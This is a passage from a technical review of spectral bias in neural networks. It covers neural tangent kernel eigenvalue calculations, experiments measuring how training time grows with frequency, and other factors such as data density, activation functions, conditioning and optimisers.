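In practical systems, spectral bias acts alongside other causes of error. Deep operator networks, for example, predict the solution of a differential equation as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found that these networks predicted slowly varying weights well and underfitted quickly varying ones. The loss function also counts some patterns more than others, which can strengthen or counteract the bias. Spectral bias did not explain why the networks overfitted one of the three equations studied more than the others.

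Image generators raise a further difficulty, because researchers usually measure the image frequencies of the pictures they produce. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues, 2026) studied generators that turn random noise into an image step by step, and compared the power at each image frequency in generated pictures and in real ImageNet photographs. The generated pictures had about 20 per cent too much power at low and middle frequencies and too little at high ones, with a shortage of nearly 60 per cent at the finest detail the pixels can show. By the end of training, the model had roughly the right amount of low frequencies but still lacked high ones. A small network trained on artificial images with only two frequencies learned the low one quickly and never learned the high one.

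The shortage of fine detail looks like spectral bias, but the training objective is another possible cause. In natural photographs, power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of frequency, so detail ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. An error measure that treats all pixels equally therefore gives fine detail very little weight. Degeorge and colleagues kept the same network but started training with a measure that balances the frequencies, then switched back to the ordinary one partway through because the balanced measure did worse later on. This reduced errors at both low and high frequencies. The improvement shows that the objective contributes to it, but they regard the origin of the shortage as an open question.

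Even a linear model, which has no nonlinear activation functions, can learn some components of its data before others. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, calculated how such a model learns to remove noise from data, the central task in diffusion models, a type of generative model. The time it takes to learn a component is inversely proportional to the component's variance, so one with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. In photographs, the fine details have little variance, so the model learns them late. Deep fully connected networks followed the same law in experiments, but convolutional networks learned many components almost at once.

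Rahaman and colleagues ruled out this explanation by giving the higher frequencies larger amplitudes, but in photographs the lower frequencies have the larger amplitudes. Strong low frequencies and spectral bias both favour coarse structure, so their effects cannot be told apart from the spectrum of the finished pictures.

The noise itself may be another cause. Diffusion training adds equal noise at every frequency, which obscures the weak high frequencies first. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) showed that this lowers the quality of high-frequency detail. Noise that degraded all frequencies at the same rate gave much better results on data dominated by high frequencies and similar results on standard images.

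*Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) documents that a trained diffusion model generates an image's coarse structure before its detail. This differs from spectral bias, which concerns the order of learning, because the model's weights are fixed during generation.

Image generators can produce too much high-frequency content as well as too little. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites earlier work in which diffusion models often produced too much, and *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found too much in some generators and too little in others. The generators in the second study shared a small rise in power at the very highest frequencies, where the power of real photographs keeps falling. Li and colleagues traced this rise to the activation functions, which create new frequencies from existing ones, much as squaring cos(x)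 produces a wave of twice the frequency. When they removed the activation functions from the part of one model that encodes and decodes images, the rise almost disappeared.

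## Why gradient descent learns low frequencies first

In a very wide network, gradient descent acts almost linearly on the network's outputs. The error then splits into separate patterns, each shrinking at its own constant rate. If the training inputs are evenly spaced around a circle, the patterns are sine waves, and a short calculation gives the rate for each frequency.

### How a correction spreads

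Let eⱼ be the remaining error at training point xⱼ, meaning the target minus the network's output f(xⱼ). With squared error, gradient descent changes each weight or bias θ by η·[e₁·∂f(x₁)/∂θ + … + eₙ·∂f(xₙ)/∂θ], where the learning rate η absorbs constant factors. If these changes are small, the output at any input x moves by

η·[K(x, x₁)·e₁ + … + K(x, xₙ)·eₙ],

where K(x, x′) is the sum, over all weights and biases, of ∂f(x)/∂θ times ∂f(x′)/∂θ. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced K in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a correction at x′ carries over to x. Nearby inputs have similar gradients, so a correction at one moves the output at the other almost as much.

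Two training points show the effect. Suppose the kernel K is 1 between each point and itself and 0.9 between the two points. If both errors are +1, one gradient step with learning rate η shrinks each error by η·(1 + 0.9) = 1.9η. If the errors are +1 and −1, the step shrinks each by only η·(1 − 0.9) = 0.1η. With η = 0.5, that is 95 per cent of the error in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. A slowly varying error has the same sign at neighbouring points, so the corrections reinforce each other, while a fast wave changes sign between them, so the corrections mostly cancel.

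For n points, the values of K fill a symmetric table with n rows and n columns. Such a table has n eigenvectors, which are patterns of errors that it only rescales, each by a number called its eigenvalue, λ. In the example the patterns are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. Any error is a sum of these patterns, and each training step multiplies the part along a pattern by (1 − ηλ). After t steps, a fraction

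(1 − ηλ)^t

of that part remains, provided that K stays the same. When ηλ is small, reducing a part to 5 per cent takes about 3/(ηλ) steps, so the learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue.

K depends on the weights, so it generally changes during training, but it barely changes in a very wide network. If the output is a sum over m hidden units divided by √m, shifting every unit's weights by about 1/√m can change the output by about 1. With 10,000 units, each weight needs to change by only about 1% of its typical starting size. Changes this small switch few ReLU units on or off at any training point, so K stays nearly constant.

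### Eigenvalues of waves on a circle

In a 2019 paper on convergence rates, Basri and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The network's input is a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and gradient descent trains the input weights and biases while the output weights stay fixed.

A unit contributes to K(x, x′) only if it is switched on at both points. K is therefore the similarity of the two inputs times the share of units that are on at both. For points separated by an angle ψ, the similarity is (1 + cos ψ)/2, counting the bias as an extra constant input. Each unit starts with a bias of zero and is on over half the circle. A randomly placed half-circle contains both points with probability (π − ψ)/(2π), so

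K(ψ) = (1 + cos ψ)·(π − ψ)/(4π), for ψ between 0 and π.

Suppose the training points are evenly spread and the error is cos(kθ). The correction at θ gives equal weight to the errors at θ + ψ and θ − ψ, and

cos(kθ + kψ) + cos(kθ − kψ) = 2cos(kψ)·cos(kθ).

Every such pair contributes a multiple of cos(kθ), and so the whole correction is a multiple of cos(kθ) too. The error keeps its shape and only its height changes, which makes the wave an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is proportional to the integral of K(ψ)·cos(kψ). Up to a common factor, the results are

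- λ₁ = 1/π² + 1/8 for frequency 1;
- λₖ = (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k;
- λₖ = 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 up.

Frequency 1 has an especially large eigenvalue because the inputs cos θ and sin θ are themselves waves of frequency 1. At high frequencies both of the other formulas shrink as 1/k². The reason is that K has a sharp corner at ψ = 0, and a corner contributes waves whose heights fall as 1/k², as in the Fourier series of the zigzag. The corner exists because ReLU units switch on abruptly. (For smooth activation functions, *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* gives a gap that grows exponentially with frequency.)

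| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Training time relative to frequency 5 | Error left when frequency 5 is down to 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.02 | almost none |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 0.36 | 0.02 per cent |
| 5 | 0.00405 | 1 | 5 per cent |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 3.9 | 46 per cent |
| 25 | 0.000162 | 25 | 89 per cent |
| 51 | 0.0000390 | 104 | 97 per cent |

The network takes about 104 times (51²/5²) as long to learn frequency 51 as frequency 5. When it has nearly finished learning frequency 5, it has hardly started on frequency 51.

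A larger learning rate cannot close the gap between low and high frequencies, because it speeds up learning at every frequency by the same factor. The learning rate also has an upper limit, because if ηλ exceeds 2 for some pattern, then 1 − ηλ is below −1 and that part of the error grows with each step. If the learning rate is low enough to keep frequency 1 stable, the error at frequency 51 needs at least about 8,700 steps to fall to 5 per cent of its initial value.

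### Tests of the square law

To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks to fit a single wave and counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5 per cent of its starting value. They repeated this for many frequencies k and fitted a power of k to the counts. For points on the surface of a sphere, they used spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere, and the theory predicts an exponent of 3. The deep network on the sphere had 5,000 training points, and all the others had 1,001.

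| Network | Data | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no biases, even frequencies | circle | 2 | 2.15 |
| One hidden layer, with biases | circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers | circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | circle | 2 | 2.11 |
| One hidden layer, no biases, even frequencies | sphere | 3 | 2.74 |
| One hidden layer, with biases | sphere | 3 | 2.87 |
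| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | sphere | 3 | 3.13 |

The predicted curves match the measurements better than the proofs guarantee. The theorem behind the calculation requires a width that grows at least as n⁷, where n is the number of training points. With 1,001 points, n⁷ is about 10²¹, but the shallow networks on the circle had 4,000 units and the deep ones had 256 per layer. The experiments do not test the absolute training time, because the paper multiplied each predicted curve by a constant to fit the measurements.

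For inputs with d coordinates, the predicted time to learn frequency k is proportional to k^d, which gives k² on the circle and k³ on the sphere. With ten coordinates, doubling the frequency would multiply the time by about 1,000. This law describes frequencies that are high compared with d. When d is much larger than k, the time depends mostly on d. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives eigenvalues proportional to d^(−k−1) in that case for a network with a fixed random hidden layer, so learning frequency 4 takes on the order of d² times as long as learning frequency 2. For images with 784 pixels, d² is about 600,000.

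Depth does not change the exponent of the eigenvalue decay at high frequencies. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) found that the eigenvalues for deep fully connected networks again fall as 1/k² on the circle and 1/k³ on the sphere once k is large. At low frequencies the decline is gentler, so a deep network, unlike a shallow one, learns frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5. Layers that fold their input can represent 2^s waves with about 2s units, but the kernel of a deep network with random weights still has small eigenvalues at high frequencies.

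### Frequency 3 without biases

The order of learning can depart from the order of frequency. Without biases, the kernel becomes

K(ψ) = cos ψ·(π − ψ)/(2π),

which has two equal corners, one at ψ = 0 and one on the opposite side of the circle, at ψ = π. Waves of even frequency have the same value at opposite points, so the corners reinforce each other. Waves of odd frequency have opposite values there, and the corners cancel. The eigenvalue is exactly zero for every odd frequency from 3 up, so the factor (1 − ηλ) is 1 and the error never shrinks. Such a network learns cos(50θ) eventually and cos(3θ) never.

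With finitely many training points, the eigenvalues are tiny instead of zero, and the matching patterns resemble odd frequencies only at the training points, as in the fit to 51 samples of cos(3θ) described earlier. In experiments on the circle, Basri and colleagues stopped training on odd frequencies when the error had not fallen significantly after 1,800 passes. Adding biases flattens the second corner and lets the network learn odd frequencies. Networks with more than one hidden layer can learn them even without biases.

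### Uneven data

Each training point adds its own push to the outputs nearby, so a region with few points receives a weaker correction. The 2020 paper by Basri and colleagues works out the consequences on the circle. If p(x) is the density of training points, the kernel's eigenfunctions satisfy

f″(x) = −(p(x)/(πλ))·f(x).

Where the density p is constant, the solutions are sines of frequency k with eigenvalue λ = p/(πk²), so the learning time is proportional to k²/p. A wave of frequency 5 in a region with a quarter of the density takes as long to learn as a wave of frequency 10 elsewhere.

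An eigenfunction therefore oscillates faster where the data are denser, twice as fast where the density is four times as high. A plain sine is no longer an eigenfunction, but the paper proves that a network learns a sine of frequency k in a time of order k²/p*, ignoring logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density on the circle.

The experiments divided the circle into three arcs with point densities in the ratio 1:2:4. The network converged 1.96 times as fast on the arc of middle density as on the sparsest, and 3.89 times as fast on the densest. On the sphere, densities two, three and four times as high sped up learning by factors of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. These factors are lower than conjectured, and the paper attributes the shortfall to sensitivity to where the points happen to fall.

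Stopping training before the network fits high frequencies is a common way to avoid fitting noise, but it works less well when the data are unevenly distributed. By the time the network has learned a low-frequency signal where data are sparse, it may already have fitted high-frequency noise where they are dense.

### A proof for other data

The circle and the sphere allow exact formulas, but the splitting of the error does not depend on them. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version for any distribution of inputs on a sphere and any bounded target values, with gradient descent training both layers of a ReLU network. Take the kernel's leading eigenfunctions, down to an eigenvalue λ. After T steps, the part of the error that lies along them is at most

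2(1 − λ)^T times its original size, plus a small constant,

if there are enough training points and hidden units.

Earlier proofs required a network wide enough to fit the whole target. In this theorem, the required width depends on the eigenvalues of the parts being learned, so a fairly narrow network can provably learn the leading parts of a target even if it can never fit the rest. The theorem limits how much low-frequency error can remain. The minimum time to learn high frequencies comes from the more exact formula for very wide networks, not from this theorem.

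When the data are unevenly distributed, the eigenfunctions are no longer sines or spherical harmonics, so low frequencies might not come first. Cao and colleagues tested this with a network of 4,096 hidden units and 1,000 points on a sphere in ten dimensions. In some runs they placed three quarters of the points on one half of the sphere, and in others they drew the points from lopsided bell-shaped distributions. The network still learned the lower-frequency parts relatively faster.

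The general result is more conditional. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, studied models that adjust only the weights of a fixed set of functions. They wrote the error at frequency k after one more step as

(1 − ηKₖₖ)·(error at k) − η·(contributions from the errors at other frequencies),

where Kₖₖ is the kernel's effect of frequency k on itself. Only when sines are eigenfunctions does the second term vanish. Otherwise the frequencies influence one another, and an error can rise for a while before it falls. Cao and colleagues saw some errors rise early in training and suggested that other parts of the target were responsible.

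Wang and Gu also split Kₖₖ into two factors: the share of the wave that the fixed functions can represent, and the average speed at which training learns that share. Either factor can keep a network from learning a high frequency. For example, a ReLU layer without biases fails on frequency 3 because it cannot represent the wave, so more training doesn't help. Wang and Gu prove that the lower frequency is learned first for pairs of waves that meet certain conditions, and state that this is not true of every pair.

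### Training only the output weights

Analyses of spectral bias report different exponents partly because they train different weights. Macià and Nakamura (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, considered a ReLU layer with one input between 0 and 1. All input weights equal 1, the kinks are evenly spaced and fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the output weights and an added straight line. If the kernel turns an error e(x) into a correction w(x), then

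w″″(x) = e(x).

Differentiating a sine of frequency k four times multiplies it by a constant times k⁴. Away from the ends of the interval, the correction to a sine-shaped error is therefore the same sine divided by that amount. The eigenvalues shrink as 1/k⁴, so n training steps are enough to learn frequencies up to about n^(1/4). Frequency 51 takes about 10,800 times as long to learn as frequency 5, compared with 104 times when the input weights are trained.

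Changing an output weight adds a multiple of the unit's ramp to the output. Changing a unit's bias shifts the ramp sideways, which adds a step. The Fourier coefficients of a ramp shrink as 1/k² with frequency k, and those of a step as 1/k. The kernel multiplies two of these functions, one for the point that causes the correction and one for the point that receives it, so its eigenvalues shrink as 1/k⁴ for output weights and 1/k² for biases. If both layers learn, their kernels add up, and the larger 1/k² term dominates at high frequencies.

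A network with a frozen hidden layer can have enough kinks to represent a fast wave and still need an impractical number of training steps to learn it. Macià and Nakamura's model can represent any smooth function, and they prove that its training error always converges to zero.

### The argument from kinks

The explanation that Rahaman and colleagues gave for their experiments needs neither a very wide network nor a constant kernel. It starts from the fact that a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces. Take a network with one input between 0 and 2π whose output has the same value at both ends. Integrating by parts twice shows that the coefficient of sin(kx) in its Fourier series is

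−(1/(πk²))·[s₁·sin(kx₁) + s₂·sin(kx₂) + …],

where sⱼ is the change of slope at the kink xⱼ. The height of the wave is therefore at most the total change of slope divided by πk². A wave of height 1 needs a total change of slope of at least 79 at frequency 5 and at least 7,900 at frequency 50.

"On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks" proves that for a ReLU network of any width and depth with d inputs, the Fourier transform of the output falls with frequency k as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction. In directions perpendicular to the boundaries between the network's linear regions, it can fall as slowly as 1/k².

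The size of these terms depends on the number of flat regions and on the network's steepest slope, which the weights limit. Training starts with modest weights and enlarges them gradually, so large slope changes, and therefore fast waves, appear late. In experiments, the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch its input grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that larger weights caused the network to fit those frequencies, since any network that fits a fast wave must become steep.

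They also derive a limit on how fast the error at each frequency can change. If a kink moves sideways by a small amount, sin(kxⱼ) changes by up to k times that amount, so the wave's height changes in proportion to k/k², or 1/k. The error at frequency k can therefore change no faster than order 1/k with one input, and order 1/k^d in most directions with d inputs. By this bound, the error at frequency 51 could change about a tenth as fast as the error at frequency 5, whereas under the kernel it changes about a hundredth as fast.

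The two rates are compatible because 1/k is an upper limit, and 1/k² is slower. Rahaman and colleagues treat the speed of the weights as independent of k, as if other errors were driving them. In the kernel calculation, only the error at frequency k moves the weights. Its effect on them also shrinks as 1/k, so the combined rate is 1/k². The measured exponents near 2 come from training on one wave at a time, which is the case the kernel calculation describes.

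### When the features move

The kernel theory assumes a very wide network, small changes in the weights and squared-error loss. With squared error, the gradient with respect to the network's output at each training point is proportional to the error there. Other losses lack this proportionality, but networks trained with them may still learn low frequencies first. Basri and colleagues also trained a network with ten hidden layers to sort points on the circle into two classes according to the value of cos(kθ), using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The training time grew as k^2.34.

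The assumption that the weights change little is the more serious one, because it means that the hidden units hardly adapt to the target. Researchers call this regime lazy training, and the alternative feature learning. Which one occurs depends partly on how the network scales its output. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) reports that dividing the sum over M hidden units by √M leads to lazy training, while dividing by M lets the units move substantially. Dividing by M gives each unit less effect on the output, so its weights have to move further.

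Depth also matters because, as Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) explain in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, departures from the infinite-width theory grow with the ratio of depth to width. A small but nonzero ratio makes feature learning possible, but uncontrolled departures can damage the kernel and make training harder.

When features move, the kernel changes during training, and so do its eigenvalues. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) measured the effect on the circle with networks of depth 4 and width 512, which saw fresh training points at every step. The targets contained an endless series of frequencies with gradually falling heights. The loss after t steps fell as

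t^(−β·max{1, 2/(1 + β)}),

where β is small if much of the target lies at frequencies that the starting kernel learns slowly. A constant kernel gives t^(−β). For β = ½, cutting the loss by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many steps with a constant kernel and about 32 times as many with moving features. For β of 1 or more, the exponent is the same in both cases. Feature learning thus speeds up the hard targets, but the remaining high frequencies still make progress slow. The formula does not carry over to a single sine, whose error shrinks exponentially under a constant kernel.

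Moving features can also turn towards the direction in which the target varies. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) trained a network with 400 hidden units on inputs with 300 coordinates, where the target, 2t² + 3t + 4sin(2t), depended only on the position t along one hidden direction. The leading eigenvector of the starting kernel was almost unaligned with that direction, while that of a kernel adapted to the target lined up with it. As the number of training points grew, the network's error approached that of the adapted kernel, even though the network had to find the direction and the kernel was given it. For sin(x) with a single input, there is no direction to find, so this advantage disappears, but the hidden units can still move their kinks.

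*Spectral Reach* (2026) compared networks that learn features with models that train only a final layer on frozen features. The kernel of the feature-learning networks kept changing throughout training, and these networks learned slow, small-eigenvalue patterns that the frozen models could not. The paper treats the changing kernel as a secondary cause and argues that the main requirement is for the training signal to concentrate on the slow patterns once the network has learned the fast ones.

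## How much of the difficulty spectral bias explains

The usual explanation for why networks struggle with sine waves is a short argument.

1. The target has a high frequency relative to the training data.
2. Gradient descent fits high frequencies slowly.
3. Training stops after a limited number of steps.
4. So the network underfits the wave.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise holds only under certain conditions, and the conclusion concerns only the training range.

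### What counts as a high frequency

Rewriting sin(100x) as sin(u), with u = 100x, does not lower its frequency, because the training range still contains the same number of waves.

The scale of the inputs affects training because the initial weights have a fixed typical size. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, its biases and input weights have the same initial spread, and its input is a plain number instead of a point on a circle. The kernel's eigenvalue for k waves on an interval of length ℓ is then about ℓ/(4π³k²). A longer interval raises this eigenvalue, but large inputs also raise the largest eigenvalue, which limits the learning rate. The table gives rough estimates of the steps needed to reduce the error on 17 waves to 5 per cent at the highest stable learning rate.

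| Input range | Steps for the same 17 waves |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | about 40,000 |
| −1 to 1 | about 12,000 |
| −10 to 10 | about 25,000 |

The wave is the same in all three rows. For training, a frequency is high when its wavelength is short compared with the distance over which a correction at one training point affects the network's output. That distance depends on the inputs, the starting weights and the activation function.

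*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* defines frequency using the kind of similarity measure that Rahaman and colleagues applied to MNIST. A pattern counts as high-frequency if averaging it over similar data points nearly flattens it. The researcher chooses how widely to average, so the line between low and high frequency depends partly on that choice.

### Slow learning and limited time

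The k² law and the measured exponents near 2 support the premise that gradient descent is slow at high frequencies. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that networks learn low frequencies first "in most reported cases". Wang and Gu also prove that, for models that start at zero and adjust only the weights of suitable fixed functions, the share of the target's wave that the model reproduces tends to zero as the frequency rises.

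If the target is a single sine, there is no slower wave to learn first, so only the number of steps matters. Powell and colleagues trained for 1,500 passes through about 7,000 points. That is 1,500 steps if each step uses all the points, and about 330,000 if each uses 32. By the estimate in the table, 1,500 steps is far too few and 330,000 is plenty.

Their network probably learned more slowly than the table suggests, because it used exponential linear units. The slope of these units is continuous, so the kernel has no sharp corner, and its eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴ at high frequencies instead of 1/k². Doubling the frequency then multiplies the training time by 16 instead of 4. Spectral bias is therefore a plausible main cause of that failure, and the near-perfect fit with sines and cosines as inputs supports this.

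Slow learning alone doesn't explain why a network's error often levels off during training, because under a constant kernel the error would keep shrinking. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* describes a plateau near 10⁻⁵ in networks that fit functions or solve equations. Wang and Lai removed the plateau by training a series of networks, each on the error left by the previous one. The remaining error moved to higher frequencies at every stage.

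### Errors that faster learning would not remove

Robin and colleagues found that networks easily learn a few slow waves but still fail to continue them beyond the training range. Once the training error is zero, its gradient is also zero, so further training doesn't change the network's output inside or outside that range.

Removing spectral bias would not help the network extrapolate either. In a network with one hidden layer, using the hat function as the activation function largely removes the bias, as described below. But a hat unit with a nonzero input weight outputs zero outside a bounded interval, so beyond the last bump the network's output is constant and cannot follow the sine. The four-step argument therefore does not explain the failure to extrapolate.

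Spectral bias can also be present without accounting for most of the error. Deep operator networks have more trouble with quickly varying weights than with slowly varying ones. However, *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* found that most of the error in the weights came from patterns that contribute a large or moderate amount to the solutions, because the loss function counts mistakes in those patterns most heavily. Changes that improved one pattern also disturbed others, though less so in wider networks. Finding both spectral bias and a large error in a network therefore does not show that the bias caused the error.

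### Nearly identical units and rounding errors

*Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty to the similarity between ReLU units. The analysis starts with a single hidden layer of units whose kinks are fixed and evenly spaced between −1 and 1. Finding the best output weights then means solving linear equations whose coefficients measure how much each pair of units overlaps.

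Two units whose kinks are close together compute almost the same function. For kinks 0.01 apart and a stretch of length 1, their correlation is 0.99996. A fast wave depends on the small differences between such neighbours, so fitting it requires large output weights that nearly cancel. This works in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every number, and the rounding errors can disturb the cancellation.

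The eigenvalues of the equations fall as 1/k⁴, as in Macià and Nakamura's model, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the ratio of the largest to the smallest grows at least as fast as n³ for n units. Rounding error hides any pattern whose eigenvalue is too small relative to the largest. Single-precision arithmetic rounds to about one part in 17 million. By a rough calculation, that leaves about 19 usable waves, while double precision leaves about 2,900. Beyond a certain point, adding units or data does not raise this limit.

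This limit applies to solving the equations in that form. A method that works directly with the units' values, instead of their overlaps, depends only on the square roots of the eigenvalues and can recover many more waves. Gradient descent doesn't solve the equations, but the same eigenvalues set its speed when only the output weights are trained. It needs tens of millions of steps to learn the waves that rounding would swamp. This spread of eigenvalues, called poor conditioning, therefore causes spectral bias in this network and adds an obstacle that more training time cannot remove.

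Zhang and colleagues find that high frequencies are still slow to learn when all the weights change and the kinks can move. They also find that crowding kinks where the target bends sharply can make the conditioning worse. By their calculation, the share of possible weight settings that approximate the target well shrinks exponentially with the target's frequency, so a random start is unlikely to be near a good solution.

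### Hats instead of ramps

Three ReLU units can form one hat function, so a ReLU network three times as wide can represent anything a network of hats can. On a bounded interval with evenly spaced kinks, hats and ReLU units represent the same piecewise linear functions.

Hats behave differently in training because each one changes the output only over a short stretch, while a ReLU unit changes it everywhere beyond its kink. If each hat spans two gaps between kinks, neighbouring hats have a correlation of 0.25, and the largest eigenvalue is at most three times the smallest, however many units there are. For n ReLU units, that ratio grows as n⁴, as *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* proves. Doubling the width of a ReLU network therefore adds the kinks needed to fit a higher-frequency wave, but it also multiplies the ratio between the fastest and slowest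 learning speeds by 16.

The paper tested this by training networks with one hidden layer of 8,000 units on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), sampled at 201 points between −π and π. The tanh and ReLU networks learned the low frequencies first, but the hat network did not.

The comparison changed more than the activation function. The hat network's starting weights were eight times as large as those of the other two, and larger starting weights can make the order of learning less distinct on their own. The highest frequency was only 5. In a second test, with two inputs, the hats were 100 times narrower and the initial learning rate was 15 times that of the ReLU network. The experiments are good evidence that spectral bias is avoidable, but they do not separate the effect of the hat's shape from the effect of its scale.

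### Networks before training

Some of the tendency towards low frequencies exists before training begins. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for networks with two inputs, computed the outputs on a grid and took their Fourier transform. ReLU networks almost always produced low-frequency functions, whatever their width, depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the typical frequency rose steeply with depth and weight size but did not depend on width.

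Teney and colleagues argue that the architecture of standard networks makes high-frequency functions rare among all weight settings, so neither random sampling nor gradient descent is likely to find them. This overlaps with the kernel explanation, since the kernel of a very wide network is also calculated from its architecture and random starting weights. In one of their experiments, a network with an architecture biased towards simple functions started training from weights that computed a complex function, but gradient descent still didn't reach a complex solution.

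They also trained networks on a periodic rule, in which the answer depended on the remainder when the sum of a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 was divided by M. The rule repeats faster when M is smaller. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it fitted every training example and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once the researchers tuned a constant that multiplied each unit's summed input.

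The network did not underfit in the failed cases, so slow learning and too little training don't explain the result. The four-step argument explains why a network might fit a flat line to a fast sine, but not why it might fit the training data perfectly and still miss the underlying rule.

Removing the preference for low frequencies altogether does not solve the problem. Teney and colleagues built a model that gave every frequency equal weight, and its outputs before training looked like white noise. They could train it with gradient descent but found it practically useless.

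### The structure of the inputs

Combette and colleagues describe spectral bias as a preference for the directions in which the network's inputs vary most. When the input is a plain number, slow variation usually dominates. They considered a very wide and deep network in the regime where the kernel stays constant, and passed each input x through a fixed layer of random sines whose frequencies cluster around a chosen value μ with spread s. The eigenvalue of frequency ω is then proportional to

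exp(−(ω − μ)²/(2s²)) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/(2s²)).

If μ is 0, the network learns low frequencies first. If μ is 20 and s is 4, with frequencies in radians per unit of x, frequency 20 has an eigenvalue about 73,000 times that of frequency 1, so the network learns frequency 20 first. This calculation is for an idealised network, but it shows that gradient descent has no built-in order for learning frequencies, and that the order depends on the inputs the network receives.

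Correlated inputs can bring back spectral bias in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). These networks put an adjustable curve, built from local bumps, on each connection instead of a fixed activation function in each unit. For statistically independent inputs, the eigenvalues of a single layer stay within a bounded ratio as the bumps become finer, so theory predicts almost no spectral bias. In *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting*, Zeng, Wang and Wang (2026) used a series' own recent values as inputs and found that KANs learned high frequencies less well as the correlation between successive values increased. Applying a cosine transform to the inputs, which makes them less correlated, greatly reduced the problem.

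The same effect slows the training of the single linear unit that forecasts a sine from its last two values. At 100 samples per wave, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.998, so their correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.998 and 0.002. Gradient descent therefore learns the sum of the two weights about 1,000 times as fast as their difference. If training stops when only the sum is right, the forecast wave decays toward zero. Forecasting from recent values avoids the extrapolation problem, but training is still slow.

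### Different optimisers

Gradient descent is slow at high frequencies because it moves along each pattern in proportion to its eigenvalue λ. Methods that also use the curvature of the error can rescale the steps. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, show that the Levenberg–Marquardt method, one of these, changes the speed from λ to

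λ/(μ + λ),

where μ is now a damping constant. With the circle eigenvalues given earlier, gradient descent learns frequency 5 about 104 times as fast as frequency 51. If μ is 0.000039, the eigenvalue of frequency 51, the speeds become 0.99 and 0.5, and the ratio drops to 2.

*Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano, 2026) proves a similar result for Newton's method, which uses the full matrix of second derivatives. For one hidden layer of smooth units such as tanh, in the limit of infinite width, the error shrinks exponentially at a rate that does not drop sharply at high frequencies, provided the damping is small. With no damping, the limiting network fits the training data in a single step. Spectral bias therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the network, and replacing gradient descent can remove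 it.

The drawback is that each Newton step takes a lot of computation, because it solves a system of equations with one unknown for every weight. Podorozhny (2026), in *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence*, found that many methods of this type became impractical beyond 15,000 to 20,000 weights. Podorozhny's own method handles each array of weights separately. On a network that reproduces an image from pixel positions, it reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 133.5 decibels, while a tuned version of Adam peaked at 78.2, so its mean squared error was about 340,000 times smaller than Adam's.

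Most of that gain came from running for longer. When Adam peaked, after about 44 minutes, the new method was at 84.2 decibels, with about a quarter of Adam's error. The new method kept improving with further training, while Adam got worse. Two other methods that use approximate curvature did not beat Adam, so second-order methods do not always fit better. The network had periodic activations, so the experiment is weak evidence about ReLU or tanh networks.

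Optimisers that fit the training data faster can also generalise worse. Jiang and colleagues trained networks with unusually large starting weights to recognise handwritten digits. In this setting, accuracy on new images rises long after the network has fitted the training images. The Levenberg–Marquardt method shortened this delay but ended with lower accuracy on new images than ordinary optimisers. Switching to an ordinary optimiser partway through restored the accuracy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the method keeps the network too close to its starting point, where its features barely change. This matters less for a noise-free sine with many samples per wave, because any reasonably smooth fit to the samples is accurate between them.

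Spectral bias can help when the data don't determine a single answer. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, trained small networks to satisfy a symmetry equation from physics that has infinitely many solutions. They gave the networks only the solution's behaviour near zero and its value at one point. The networks came within a few per cent of the physically correct functions, which are unusually smooth. ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks, did worse than tanh and GELU networks.

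### Periodic functions of many inputs

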